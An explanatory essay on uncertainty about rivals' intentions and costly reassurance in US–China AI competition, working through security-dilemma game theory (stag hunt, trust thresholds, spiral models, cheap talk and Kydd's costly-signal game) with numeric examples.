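# Uncertainty about rivals' intentions and costly reassurance in AI competition

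## Why a rival's intentions matter in AI competition

Scholars of international politics often attribute arms races between states that would rather avoid them to uncertainty about intentions. A government can count a rival's weapons more easily than it can learn what the rival means to do with them, so it arms against the worst case. The rival may see this buildup as hostile and arm in response. *Reassurance* is action meant to convince a rival that one's intentions are benign, and much of the theory concerns when the rival should believe it.

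The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. The United States and China keep racing to build more powerful AI models while voicing concern about the risks, as the Associated Press reported in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). If both governments mean what they say about risk, each might prefer that both hold back, but neither can be sure that the other shares that preference.

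### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the best-known statement of the problem, which it calls the security dilemma. No authority above states can enforce a bargain between them, so each looks after its own safety, and "one state's gain in security often inadvertently threatens others". Individuals can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. Britain could not do so before the First World War, because it needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and a navy that large could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that German superiority at sea would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring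 Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were partly right. Germany did intend its navy as an instrument against Britain, but the British often forgot that the Royal Navy could threaten German trade and colonies in every quarrel.

The security dilemma gets worse when governments do not notice it. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that any nation complaining about the NATO treaty should remember the proverb that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was itself evidence of Soviet aggression. In Jervis's account, a government makes this mistake when it assumes that its rival knows its arms are defensive, and then concludes that a rival who arms in response must be planning an attack. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake. They were familiar with the security dilemma and mindful of how the previous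 war had started, but this did not help them recognize which kind of rival they faced. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy, and Jervis holds that this policy helped destroy Europe.

### Two games

Whether a state needs to know its rival's intentions depends on what the state itself wants, as two simple games show. One, the stag hunt, comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters keep their posts, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a poorer meal and leaves the others with nothing. For states, keeping one's post represents restraint and chasing the rabbit represents racing. In each box, the first number is the outcome's rank for state A and the second is its rank for state B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

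| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma the top two ranks change places. Each state would most like to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this second game, A does better by racing whether B restrains itself (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1), so A would race even if it knew what B would do. In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what B will do. If A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will restrain itself, and the ranks are treated as payoffs, restraint is worth 3.7 to A on average and racing 2.9, so A restrains itself. At 10 percent the figures are 1.3 and 2.1, so A races, although it still likes joint restraint best.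 A's choice also depends on how much it would lose by guessing wrong. Jervis remarks that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to take the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

Repetition reduces the difference between the games. If two states play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with no fixed end, each may find it worthwhile to cooperate for as long as the other does, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

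Real rivals may have different preferences, and each government knows its own but has to guess the other's. A *security-seeking state* wants to be safe and prefers joint restraint to exploiting a rival's restraint, as in the stag hunt. An *expansionist state* would exploit a rival's restraint to gain dominance, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Even if A and B are both security-seeking, A may race because it thinks B could be expansionist. B knows it is harmless but may race because it expects A to suspect otherwise. The *trust threshold* is the minimum probability that A must assign to B being security-seeking before A will hold back. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may want more later.

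### Types, signals and cheap talk

A used-car sale shows how one party might learn what another privately knows. The seller knows whether the car is sound, and the buyer does not. Economists call that private fact the seller's *type*. If the seller says "It has never given me any trouble," the buyer learns little, because the owner of a wreck can say this as easily as the owner of a good car. Such a statement is *cheap talk*. A written promise to pay for every repair in the first year is more informative, because the owner of a wreck expects larger bills than the owner of a good car. The promise is a *costly signal*, an action that reveals type because one type finds it more expensive or risky than the other does. An expense that is the same for both owners, such as a fresh coat of paint, would not reveal the seller's type.

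States want to know whether a rival government is security-seeking or expansionist, but an announcement of peaceful aims doesn't help them tell, because either type would make it. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University that has studied signaling in AI, describes costly signals as statements or actions that will bring the sender political, reputational or monetary losses if it fails to follow through. That definition fits the repair promise well, but it doesn't cover whether the losses would hurt an expansionist state more than a security-seeking one, which a worried rival needs to know.

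### The race between the United States and China

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the strongest in China. The American firms have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one recent year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Washington also restricts China's access to the most advanced chips. According to the German broadcaster DW, Chinese firms have responded by concentrating on dozens of open models built on "good enough" technology. Outsiders can download these models and run them themselves.

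Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones depend on who measures and when. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four months to 14. In April 2026, the US government's testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. People notice less of a difference when they compare answers side by side. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists voting scores for March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for Alibaba. Under the usual chess-rating formula, voters would choose Anthropic's model about 58 times in 100.

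On July 16, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world for general ability that month, according to the Associated Press. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. A week later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published tests of the model's hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed it significantly below the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks built around real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average.

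Estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI still differed in autumn 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and an American crackdown on the copying of models. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one is a percentage of a test score and the other a length of time, and a model can please people in conversation but still fail at breaking into a network. As of late 2026, China appears to trail by some months, and by more on the hardest tasks than in everyday use.

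A government considering restraint needs to look beyond today's gap between American and Chinese AI. In the December post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the figure to estimate is the gap that would remain if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and *distillation* (training one model on another's output). If the derived part is large, slowing the American frontier would also slow China, and the United States would lose less of its lead by pausing than the raw gap suggests. If the homegrown part is large, China could keep advancing during the pause.

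American officials had to make a similar judgment about the hydrogen bomb. Jervis recounts that opponents of a crash program believed the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A state can wait to see what its rival does if it could withstand being cheated, but not if it thinks a few months could decide everything.

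### What restraint would mean

A state could show restraint in AI in several ways, each with different risks. It could slow or cap *training runs*, the weeks or months of computation on many chips that produce a model, but a rival might then overtake it. It could allow powerful models to exist but limit their use, for instance by keeping them out of certain weapons. The state would give up less of its technical lead this way, but outsiders would struggle to check the limits and the state could quickly reverse them. It could also tell its rival about its models' abilities, test results or accidents, perhaps through an alert system of the kind the United States proposed to China in September 2026, but this might give away useful secrets.

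Public positions on these options do not establish what anyone intends. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also said that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the world. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing has said it takes AI safety seriously and has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. George Chen, a consultant they interviewed, said that China regards a "zero sum" American mindset as the main problem. A party that wanted only safety could sincerely hold either position, but either would also suit a party that wanted dominance.

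### Why intentions are hard to read in AI

Jervis argued that the security dilemma would nearly disappear if weapons for defense looked different from weapons for attack. Peaceful states could then buy only defensive weapons and recognize one another by their purchases. They would also have warning of aggression, because an attacker would need time to build offensive weapons. The distinction is hard to draw even for tanks and ships. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis partly disagreed, because fixed forts cannot be used to invade another country.

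Little in AI shows its purpose as clearly as a fort does, because the same chips and models serve medicine, commerce and war. Governments have often judged a rival's railways and ports by whether they had commercial value, and became alarmed when they had none. Almost everything in AI has commercial value, so that test gives them no reason for alarm or reassurance. Kimi K3 is a general-purpose product, yet it completed an entire simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Software is also hard to observe. A satellite can photograph a data center but cannot show what the chips inside are computing, and an army can use a commercial model without building anything new.

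Private ownership makes a rival's intentions even harder to judge. Companies lead much of the innovation, CSET notes, and their motives may differ from those of their home governments. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with "Chinese government awareness", Lim and Kok report. China called the charge groundless. Even if the copying took place as described, it would look much the same whether firms short of chips were trying to keep up cheaply or a state was seeking dominance.

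### Three things a rival may not know

People who discuss "uncertainty" in AI competition often fail to distinguish between uncertainty about what a rival can do, what it wants, and how dangerous it thinks AI is.

Capability is the easiest of these to study, as the testing of Kimi K3 shows, although public tests miss whatever a company or an army has not released. But capability is a poor guide to aims. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* recalls that President Kennedy's central question in the Cuban Missile Crisis was how far Moscow would go, which he could not learn from estimates of missile numbers. Jervis describes a similar limit to inspection, which can relieve immediate worries and warn of trouble but cannot guarantee that a state will not turn aggressive later.

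A government's beliefs about the dangers of AI can easily be mistaken for its aims. The stag hunt assumes that both players prefer mutual cooperation, which here means joint restraint. But a government that thinks advanced AI is about as hazardous as ordinary software sees little to gain from joint restraint, and will race without wanting to dominate anyone. A rival that believes the danger is grave may conclude that this government has expansionist aims. Evidence about AI's hazards might change the first government's course, but promises of good behavior from its rival would not address its reason for racing, because it is not acting out of fear.

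An expansionist government may also sincerely fear losing control of its own systems and spend heavily on making them safe. Such spending is good evidence that it takes the danger seriously, but is little help in predicting what it would do if its rival stopped.

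## Formal models: how mistrust defeats joint restraint

Game theorists have worked out how much trust two states need before they can risk holding back. Their simplest model has two types of state, security-seeking and expansionist. Later models add intermediate types, observation errors and doubts about what the rival believes. Some of these additions make joint restraint much harder, and a few make it easier.

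### The trust threshold

The earlier tables only ranked outcomes. Finding a threshold also requires specifying how much better or worse each outcome is. The numbers below are invented, but they rank the outcomes as in the stag hunt for a security-seeking state and as in the prisoner's dilemma for an expansionist one.

| The state's choice | The rival's choice | Payoff if security-seeking | Payoff if expansionist |
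|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain itself | Restrain itself | 4 | 3 |
| Race | Restrain itself | 3 | 4 |
| Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Restrain itself | Race | 0 | 0 |

As before, an expansionist state always races. A security-seeking state has to weigh the odds. Let p be the probability it gives to its rival being security-seeking too, and suppose that a security-seeking rival would hold back. If the state restrains itself, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, an average of 4p. If it races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when 4p is larger than 2 + p, which happens once p passes two-thirds. The same result in a more general form is:

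trust threshold = (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)) = 2/3

Compared with racing, a state that holds back loses 2 − 0 = 2 if its rival races and gains 4 − 3 = 1 if its rival also holds back.

If two security-seeking states each see a 50 percent chance that the other is security-seeking, each expects an average payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had held back. This happens even though neither state reasoned badly or wanted to dominate the other.

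Joint restraint requires each state to trust the other. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, the economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) consider a state whose good intentions are common knowledge but which doubts its rival's. If its doubts are strong enough, it will race, and its rival, expecting this, will race too. Enough trust on both sides makes joint restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two benign states will still race if each expects the other to.

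### When being exploited costs more

The threshold rises as the loss from being exploited grows. The next table changes only the payoff from holding back while the rival races.

| Payoff when exploited | Loss compared with both racing | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 67% |
| −2 | 4 | 80% |
| −7 | 9 | 90% |
| −17 | 19 | 95% |
| −97 | 99 | 99% |

A government belongs near the bottom of this table if it thinks a rival with a monopoly on advanced AI could dominate it permanently. Such a government might race even if it were 95 percent sure that its rival was benign.

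Fear of AI accidents has the opposite effect. Suppose both governments come to believe that two racing states would probably cause a disaster, and the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 0.5. Being exploited is then only slightly worse than both racing, and the threshold drops to one-third. If a single racing state would be just as likely to cause the disaster, every outcome except joint restraint gets worse by 1.5, and the threshold is 44 percent. So a government that worries about losing control of AI needs less trust in its rival than one that worries only about losing the race. Most governments that worry at all probably worry about both, and they cannot use the model to decide how to weigh one fear against the other.

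### How arming breeds suspicion

In the models so far, each state's level of trust is fixed in advance. In the *spiral model*, it changes as each state sees the other arming. Jervis attributed such spirals partly to governments' failure to understand them. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) showed that fully rational governments can also fall into them.

In Kydd's model, each state gathers private intelligence about the other that is right more often than wrong. A security-seeking state that receives a good report is trusting, and one that receives a bad report is fearful. Neither state knows what the other has learned, so each is unsure both what its rival wants and how frightened it is. Kydd needs both uncertainties to produce a spiral. In one outcome of the game, trusting security-seekers hold back, while fearful ones and expansionist states build weapons.

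An example with made-up figures shows why suspicion then grows. A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is security-seeking and a 40 percent chance that it is expansionist. A also thinks that every expansionist state would arm, and that four in ten security-seeking states would be fearful enough to do so. The chance that B is security-seeking and will arm is therefore 24 percent. When B does arm, A can rule out only a security-seeking B that isn't fearful enough to arm, so its trust in B falls from 60 percent to 37.5 percent (24/64). A has read the evidence correctly, even if B armed only because it feared A.

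Restraint can also reassure. If B does not arm, A learns that B is security-seeking, because no other type would hold back in this outcome. Kydd found that weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially costly, are the most likely to show that they mean no harm by not arming.

### How small doubts spread

In Kydd's model, security-seeking states have no reason to arm if expansionist states are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found that even a tiny chance of meeting an aggressive rival can make an arms race certain. The results differ because Baliga and Sjöström's model also includes states between these two types.

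In their model, two governments decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. Each knows its own cost of building, which includes money, political trouble and moral reluctance, but not its rival's. A government with a very low cost builds no matter what its rival does. The higher a government's cost, the more confident it must be that its rival is building before it will build too. If the outcome where neither builds counts as zero, the security-seeking state in the example above has a cost of 2, gains 1 if it alone builds, and loses 4 if only its rival builds.

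Suppose the loss is still 4, but the gain from building alone is only 0.03 and governments' costs are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. One government in a hundred has a cost below 0.03 and will always build. A government with a cost of 0.05 would prefer not to, but a 1 percent chance of losing 4 is enough to change its mind. When all governments in this position decide to build, the share that builds rises to 2.3 percent. That frightens governments with slightly higher costs, and the share rises to 4.1 percent, then 6.4 percent, and reaches 100 percent at the twelfth step. Governments work through these steps before anyone acts, so the race starts immediately.

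Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the *multiplier condition*. For every cost c, the share of governments with costs below c, multiplied by the loss from being the only one without the weapon, must be at least c. If low-cost governments are too rare, the condition fails and the fear can stop spreading before it reaches everyone. It can also stop spreading if one government's cost is public knowledge and few governments would build regardless. A government that can prove it has little interest in racing may therefore reassure a rival whose own cost is unknown.

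### When talk helps

Cheap talk seems unlikely to solve this problem, since any government has a reason to sound peaceful, and it can even make matters worse. Kydd mentions a 1907 interview in which the kaiser told a Daily Telegraph reporter that Germany was building its navy for use against Japan, a claim that further damaged relations with Britain.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an arrangement in which talk can prevent an arms race. The mildest governments, which are the great majority, say "Dove". So do the very toughest, which intend to arm anyway and want to catch their rivals unprepared. Only a small group in the middle says "Hawk". If both governments say "Dove", the mild ones stay unarmed. If both say "Hawk", neither arms, since each has shown that it is not one of the very toughest. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm. Baliga and Sjöström also proved that the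 more obvious arrangement, in which tougher governments say "Hawk" and milder ones say "Dove", always ends in an arms race.

Governments in the middle group are honest because they most want to match their rival. They say "Hawk" even though it makes a race more likely, because it removes any doubt about what the rival will do. Since the middle group says "Hawk", a mild government that hears "Dove" is facing either another mild government or one of the rare impostors, and it can accept the risk of not arming. As impostors become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

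Mild governments are sometimes deceived. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler as an example of an impostor. In 1935 he signed a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of the British fleet, and he had no intention of respecting it. They cite Ronald Reagan as an example of a hawk who could still make peace. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it.

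This solution requires the gain from arming alone to be small. If the first to move gets a large advantage, even a government that expects its rival to hold back may want to race. Baliga and Sjöström say that their results on talk do not apply in that case, which is a serious limitation for AI if a lead of a few months could be decisive. Governments might also ignore each other's messages, which is always a possible outcome in games of this kind.

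In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, the same two economists, Baliga and Sjöström (2019), later concluded that toughness provokes toughness when conflict does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. In other conditions, a state that expects its rival to be tough has more reason to back down, and reassurance might then invite the rival to push harder.

### When states are unsure which game they are playing

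In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay 2013), two governments race even though each is certain that both are trustworthy. They are unsure whether technology favors attack, which would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, or defense, which would put them in a stag hunt. Each government makes its own estimate of the balance, which may be slightly wrong. A government whose estimate favors attack by a wide enough margin is sure that attack has the advantage, and races.

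Even two governments with high estimates cannot safely hold back. Suppose they could, and take a government with the lowest estimate at which it would still hold back. Its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below its own as above it, and a rival with a lower estimate would race. So this government can be only about 50 percent confident that its rival will hold back. With the payoffs used above, it needs to be 67 percent confident, so it would do better to race, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies however high that lowest estimate is, so neither government ever holds back.

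These governments fail to achieve joint restraint because each is unsure about the other's doubts. A government may be sure that defense has the advantage, sure that its rival is sure, and even sure that its rival knows this, but somewhere further along this chain of beliefs it is no longer certain. No real leader follows the chain to its end, and Acharya and Ramsay present it as a metaphor for leaders' fears about how their counterparts see them. Laboratory experiments such as those of Yoder and Haynes test how people actually behave in a security dilemma.

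In this version of the model, restraint is impossible if the trust threshold is above one-half, but it can survive if the threshold is lower, as it is in both AI accident examples above. Shared fear of a disaster could therefore both lower the amount of trust each government needs and stop small doubts from unraveling cooperation.

Acharya and Ramsay then let the governments talk, and get worse results than Baliga and Sjöström did. They prove that, with the payoffs used here, both governments still race if only one can speak and it has a limited number of messages to choose from. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, they prove that talk fails when joint restraint is barely better than exploiting a rival's restraint. The difference in payoff would have to be less than 2/7 for this proof to apply to the example. It is 1, so the proof doesn't settle whether talk would fail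 there.

The two pairs disagree about talk because they assume different kinds of private information. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments have different costs and therefore different reasons for speaking, so their messages sort them into groups. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both governments are trying to estimate the same fact, and no similar difference separates those that mean to hold back from those that do not. Rivals in AI have both problems. Washington and Beijing can doubt each other's aims, and they can also be unsure whether a short lead would be decisive and what the other believes about it. Assurances of good intentions address only the doubt about aims.

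Acharya and Ramsay think their result fits the outbreak of the First World War better than that of the Second, because governments in 1914 were unsure how much an attacker would gain, while Germany in 1939 wanted to overturn the existing order. They also suspect that costly signals would often succeed where talk fails.

### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Governments can also be wrong about what a rival has done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky define *mistrust* as uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, and *misperception* as imperfect observation of its actions. *Misunderstanding* is uncertainty about what the rival has perceived in the past or how trusting it is now. They see something like this in the US–China dispute over Taiwan, where most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to the island was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as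 a significant escalation.

The effect of misperception is clearest when states take turns. Suppose A moves first and B sees what A has done before responding. If A races, B races too, and A gets 2. If A restrains itself, it gets 4 from a security-seeking B and 0 from an expansionist one, so restraint is worthwhile once A's trust in B passes one-half. Two states with 60 percent trust in each other would race if they had to choose at the same time, but they can hold back if one goes first. (This assumes that an expansionist state never holds back as a trick, which the reassurance game allows it to do.)

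Misperception gradually removes this benefit. If B mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten, the first state to move needs 56 percent trust. If B makes the mistake one time in four, the threshold is back at two-thirds and going first no longer helps. Acemoglu and Wolitzky speculate that such mistakes are more common where military actions are hard to observe, as in covert or cyber operations. Much of AI development is also hard to observe.

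When the states play many rounds, the outcome depends on whether each knows when the other has misread it. If both can see these mistakes, two security-seeking states always end up cooperating. When B misreads A's restraint and races, A understands why and keeps holding back until B reads it correctly.

A single misreading can destroy trust permanently if the other side doesn't know it happened. Suppose two security-seeking states each have 70 percent trust in the other and misread restraint as racing 5 percent of the time. A restrains itself in the first round, but B thinks A has raced. B's trust in A falls to about 10 percent, and B races when its turn comes. A allows for the possibility that B misread its move, but misreadings are rare, so A thinks B is much more likely to be hostile, and A's trust falls to about 19 percent. A now races as well, which confirms B's suspicion, and trust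 never recovers.

Better intelligence would make this kind of accident less frequent. It would also make each one harder to undo, because a government that is seldom wrong has more confidence in what it thinks it saw. A way for B to tell A what B had seen might help more, if A believed it.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider states that know only their rival's latest move, in which case conflict need not be permanent. After enough time, such a state realizes that the current hostility could easily have started with someone's mistake many rounds ago, and so is weak evidence of the rival's aims. It takes a chance on restraint, and peace returns until another mistake eventually ends it. They compare this with Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 onward, with periods of peace in between. Hard-line leaders negotiated the power-sharing agreement of 1957,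 so the peace did not depend on either side becoming more moderate.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this model to dispute a conclusion in Kydd's 2005 book on trust. Kydd argued that tragic spirals, in which both states are security-seeking, are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts", particularly as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for games that states play once. In the model with short memories, however, the share of time that two benign states spend in conflict does not shrink to zero even as mistakes become extremely rare, because each conflict lasts longer. Neither side can determine from theory alone how many real rivalries are tragic, and a government in such a rivalry would find it hard to recognize it as tragic.

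### Offensive and defensive realists

Realist scholars have long disagreed about how a state should deal with this uncertainty. Offensive realists think it should assume the worst. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer assumes, among other things, that "states can never be certain about other states' intentions" and that survival is their main goal. He concludes that great powers will fear each other, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get. Rosato (2026) is similarly pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete.

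Defensive realists think that benign states can often recognize one another. One of them, Charles Glaser, argued in 1995 that cooperation, or even unilateral restraint, can be a state's best way to make itself safer. He returned to the argument in *Fear Factor* (Foreign Affairs, 2024), using the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as an example. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a near-total ban on missile defenses that could have threatened each other's ability to retaliate. They wanted to avoid a more intense arms race, which might have tempted one of them to attack in a crisis.

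Both camps accept that intentions are uncertain, so they must disagree about something else. In the threshold model, a state needs only 67 percent confidence in its rival. An offensive realist therefore needs another assumption to get from "never certain" to "always compete". One possibility is that being exploited would be so disastrous that the threshold is close to 100 percent. Another is that nothing a rival does can raise a state's trust in it. A third is that states have endless doubts about each other's doubts, as in Acharya and Ramsay's model. Acharya and Ramsay say their results support the logic of offensive realism, but they stop short of endorsing it as an account of the world.

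Defensive realists think a state can raise trust by changing its military posture to reveal its aims, for example by giving up weapons useful mainly for attack. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, argues that their account of when this is possible is incomplete. Tang, in *Fear in International Politics*, argues that there are only two basic positions on how to cope with fear of others' intentions, and that neither follows from realists' other assumptions. If so, realists cannot settle which position is right by reasoning from anarchy and survival.

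How much a state would lose by being exploited is a separate issue from whether trust can be raised, and AI may affect the two differently. The more strongly a government believes that the loser of an AI race would be at the winner's mercy, the stronger the offensive realists' case becomes. But even with a threshold of 95 percent, restraint is still possible if a security-seeking state can do something that an expansionist one would be unwilling to copy.

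## Formal models: when a costly signal can be believed

A government that does not trust its rival enough to risk everything may still be willing to risk something small. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, based a theory of reassurance on costly signals and developed it further in a 2005 book on trust. The theory's central result is that two trustworthy states can reassure each other if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

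### Risking part of the stake first

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes Kydd's game, in which two states choose twice between restraint and racing. The first choice covers only part of the stakes. Each state then sees what the other did, revises its trust, and makes the second choice, which covers the rest. In AI, the first part might be a three-month limit on training runs, and the second the competition that follows.

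Kydd wanted to know when this game has a *separating equilibrium*, in which the two types act differently and so reveal which type they are. (In a *pooling equilibrium*, both types act alike, so their actions reveal nothing.) In the separating equilibrium, security-seeking states restrain themselves in the first round, and do so again in the second only if their rival also held back. Expansionist states race in both rounds. This equilibrium exists only if neither type would do better by acting differently in the first round, which depends on how much the states risk in that round.

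Let a be the share of the stake that the states risk in the first round, and t the probability that each state assigns to the other being security-seeking. The payoffs are those of the single-round example, divided between the rounds in proportion to the stakes.

A security-seeking state that restrains itself first gets 4 in total from a security-seeking rival. Against an expansionist rival, it gets nothing on the first share and 2 on the rest, or 2(1 − a). If it races first, it gets 3 on the first share from a security-seeking rival. That rival then takes it for an expansionist and races too, so it gets only 2 on the rest, or 2 + a in total. Two states that race throughout get 2 each. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when

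4t + 2(1 − a)(1 − t) ≥ (2 + a)t + 2(1 − t), which simplifies to **a ≤ 2t/(2 − t)**.

An expansionist state could copy this restraint and race once its rival has relaxed. Against a security-seeking rival, it would get 3 on the first share and 4 on the rest, or 4 − a. If it races at once, it gets 4 on the first share and 2 on the rest, or 2 + 2a. Against another expansionist, copying brings 2(1 − a) and racing brings 2. Racing at once is at least as good as copying when

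(2 + 2a)t + 2(1 − t) ≥ (4 − a)t + 2(1 − a)(1 − t), which simplifies to **a ≥ 2t/(2 + t)**.

The next table gives the average payoffs for three different first steps when trust is 50 percent.

| Share risked first | Security-seeking state restrains itself first | Security-seeking state races first | Expansionist state restrains itself first | Expansionist state races first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | **2.8** | 2.1 | **2.7** | 2.2 |
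| 50% | **2.5** | 2.25 | 2.25 | **2.5** |
| 80% | 2.2 | **2.4** | 1.8 | **2.8** |

If the first step is only 20 percent, an expansionist state gives up little by waiting and may later exploit a trusting rival over the remaining 80 percent. It therefore copies the signal, and the signal stops working. If the first step is 80 percent, an expansionist state would not take it, but a security-seeking state also finds it too dangerous. At 50 percent, only a security-seeking state is willing to take the step, so its rival can believe the signal. At this level of trust, any first step between 40 and 67 percent has the same effect.

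Two security-seeking states with 50 percent trust would race in a single round and get 2 each. If they risk half the stake first, both hold back twice and get 4 each. But a security-seeking state that risks half the stake first against an expansionist one ends up with 1, when it could have had 2 by racing.

### How wide the window is

A suitable first step exists at every level of trust above zero. Yoder and Haynes explain that both types of state lose equally when a rival exploits their restraint, but only an expansionist state, by showing restraint, also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. A security-seeking state is therefore always willing to risk a little more than an expansionist one. Kydd concluded in the 2005 book that security-seeking states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

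| Trust in the rival | Smallest step an expansionist state won't copy | Largest step a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 35% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 67% | 50% | 100% |

In the last row, trust has reached the threshold for a single round, so a security-seeking state would restrain itself over the whole stake at once. The smallest convincing step gets smaller as trust falls, because an expansionist state has less reason to pretend when its rival is probably expansionist too. The rival would often exploit it first, and it would rarely get a chance to exploit the rival later.

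At 10 percent trust, the range of suitable step sizes is only one percentage point wide. To choose a step within it, both governments would need to know how much they trust each other and how each values every outcome. In the model they know this, but no real government does. Kydd's result guarantees that a suitable step exists, but that doesn't help much if governments can't work out how large it should be.

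The window also narrows when exploitation does more damage. Suppose the payoff for an exploited state is −17, which raised the single-round threshold to 95 percent. If trust is 50 percent, the first step must be between 9.1 and 10 percent of the stake. If the payoff is −97, the step must be almost exactly 2 percent. Even a government that greatly fears domination could therefore take part in this kind of reassurance, but only if the first step is small and very precisely sized. This assumes that the stake can be divided and that a state exploited in the first round is no weaker in the second.

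If trust is low and the first step is larger than the window allows, everyone races. If the step is too small, some expansionist states copy it, and restraint becomes weak evidence that a state is security-seeking. With trust at 50 percent, for example, a security-seeking state that sees restraint can safely continue only if no more than half of expansionist states are pretending. When trust is already high, a small first step reveals nothing because both types take it, and the expansionists attack in the second round, when more is at stake. Everyone may also race throughout because everyone expects it, but Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to cooperate.

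Yoder and Haynes think that Kydd's game refutes offensive realism as a theory of rational states, because rational states cannot ignore a signal that only one type of state would send. They add that Acharya and Ramsay's more pessimistic result doesn't count against Kydd, since governments in that model can only talk. When they tested the game on people in a laboratory, costly signals built trust as Kydd described, but players cooperated much less often than his model predicts.

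*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) applies Kydd's logic to a model where new players replace old ones over time and may misperceive what has happened. When reassurance is moderately costly, ordinary players sometimes offer it, but only after a worrying private signal. Aggressive players imitate them often enough that the receiver could reasonably either believe or doubt the reassurance. Even a small chance that these private exchanges become public can trap the players in lasting peace or lasting conflict.

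### Four kinds of cost

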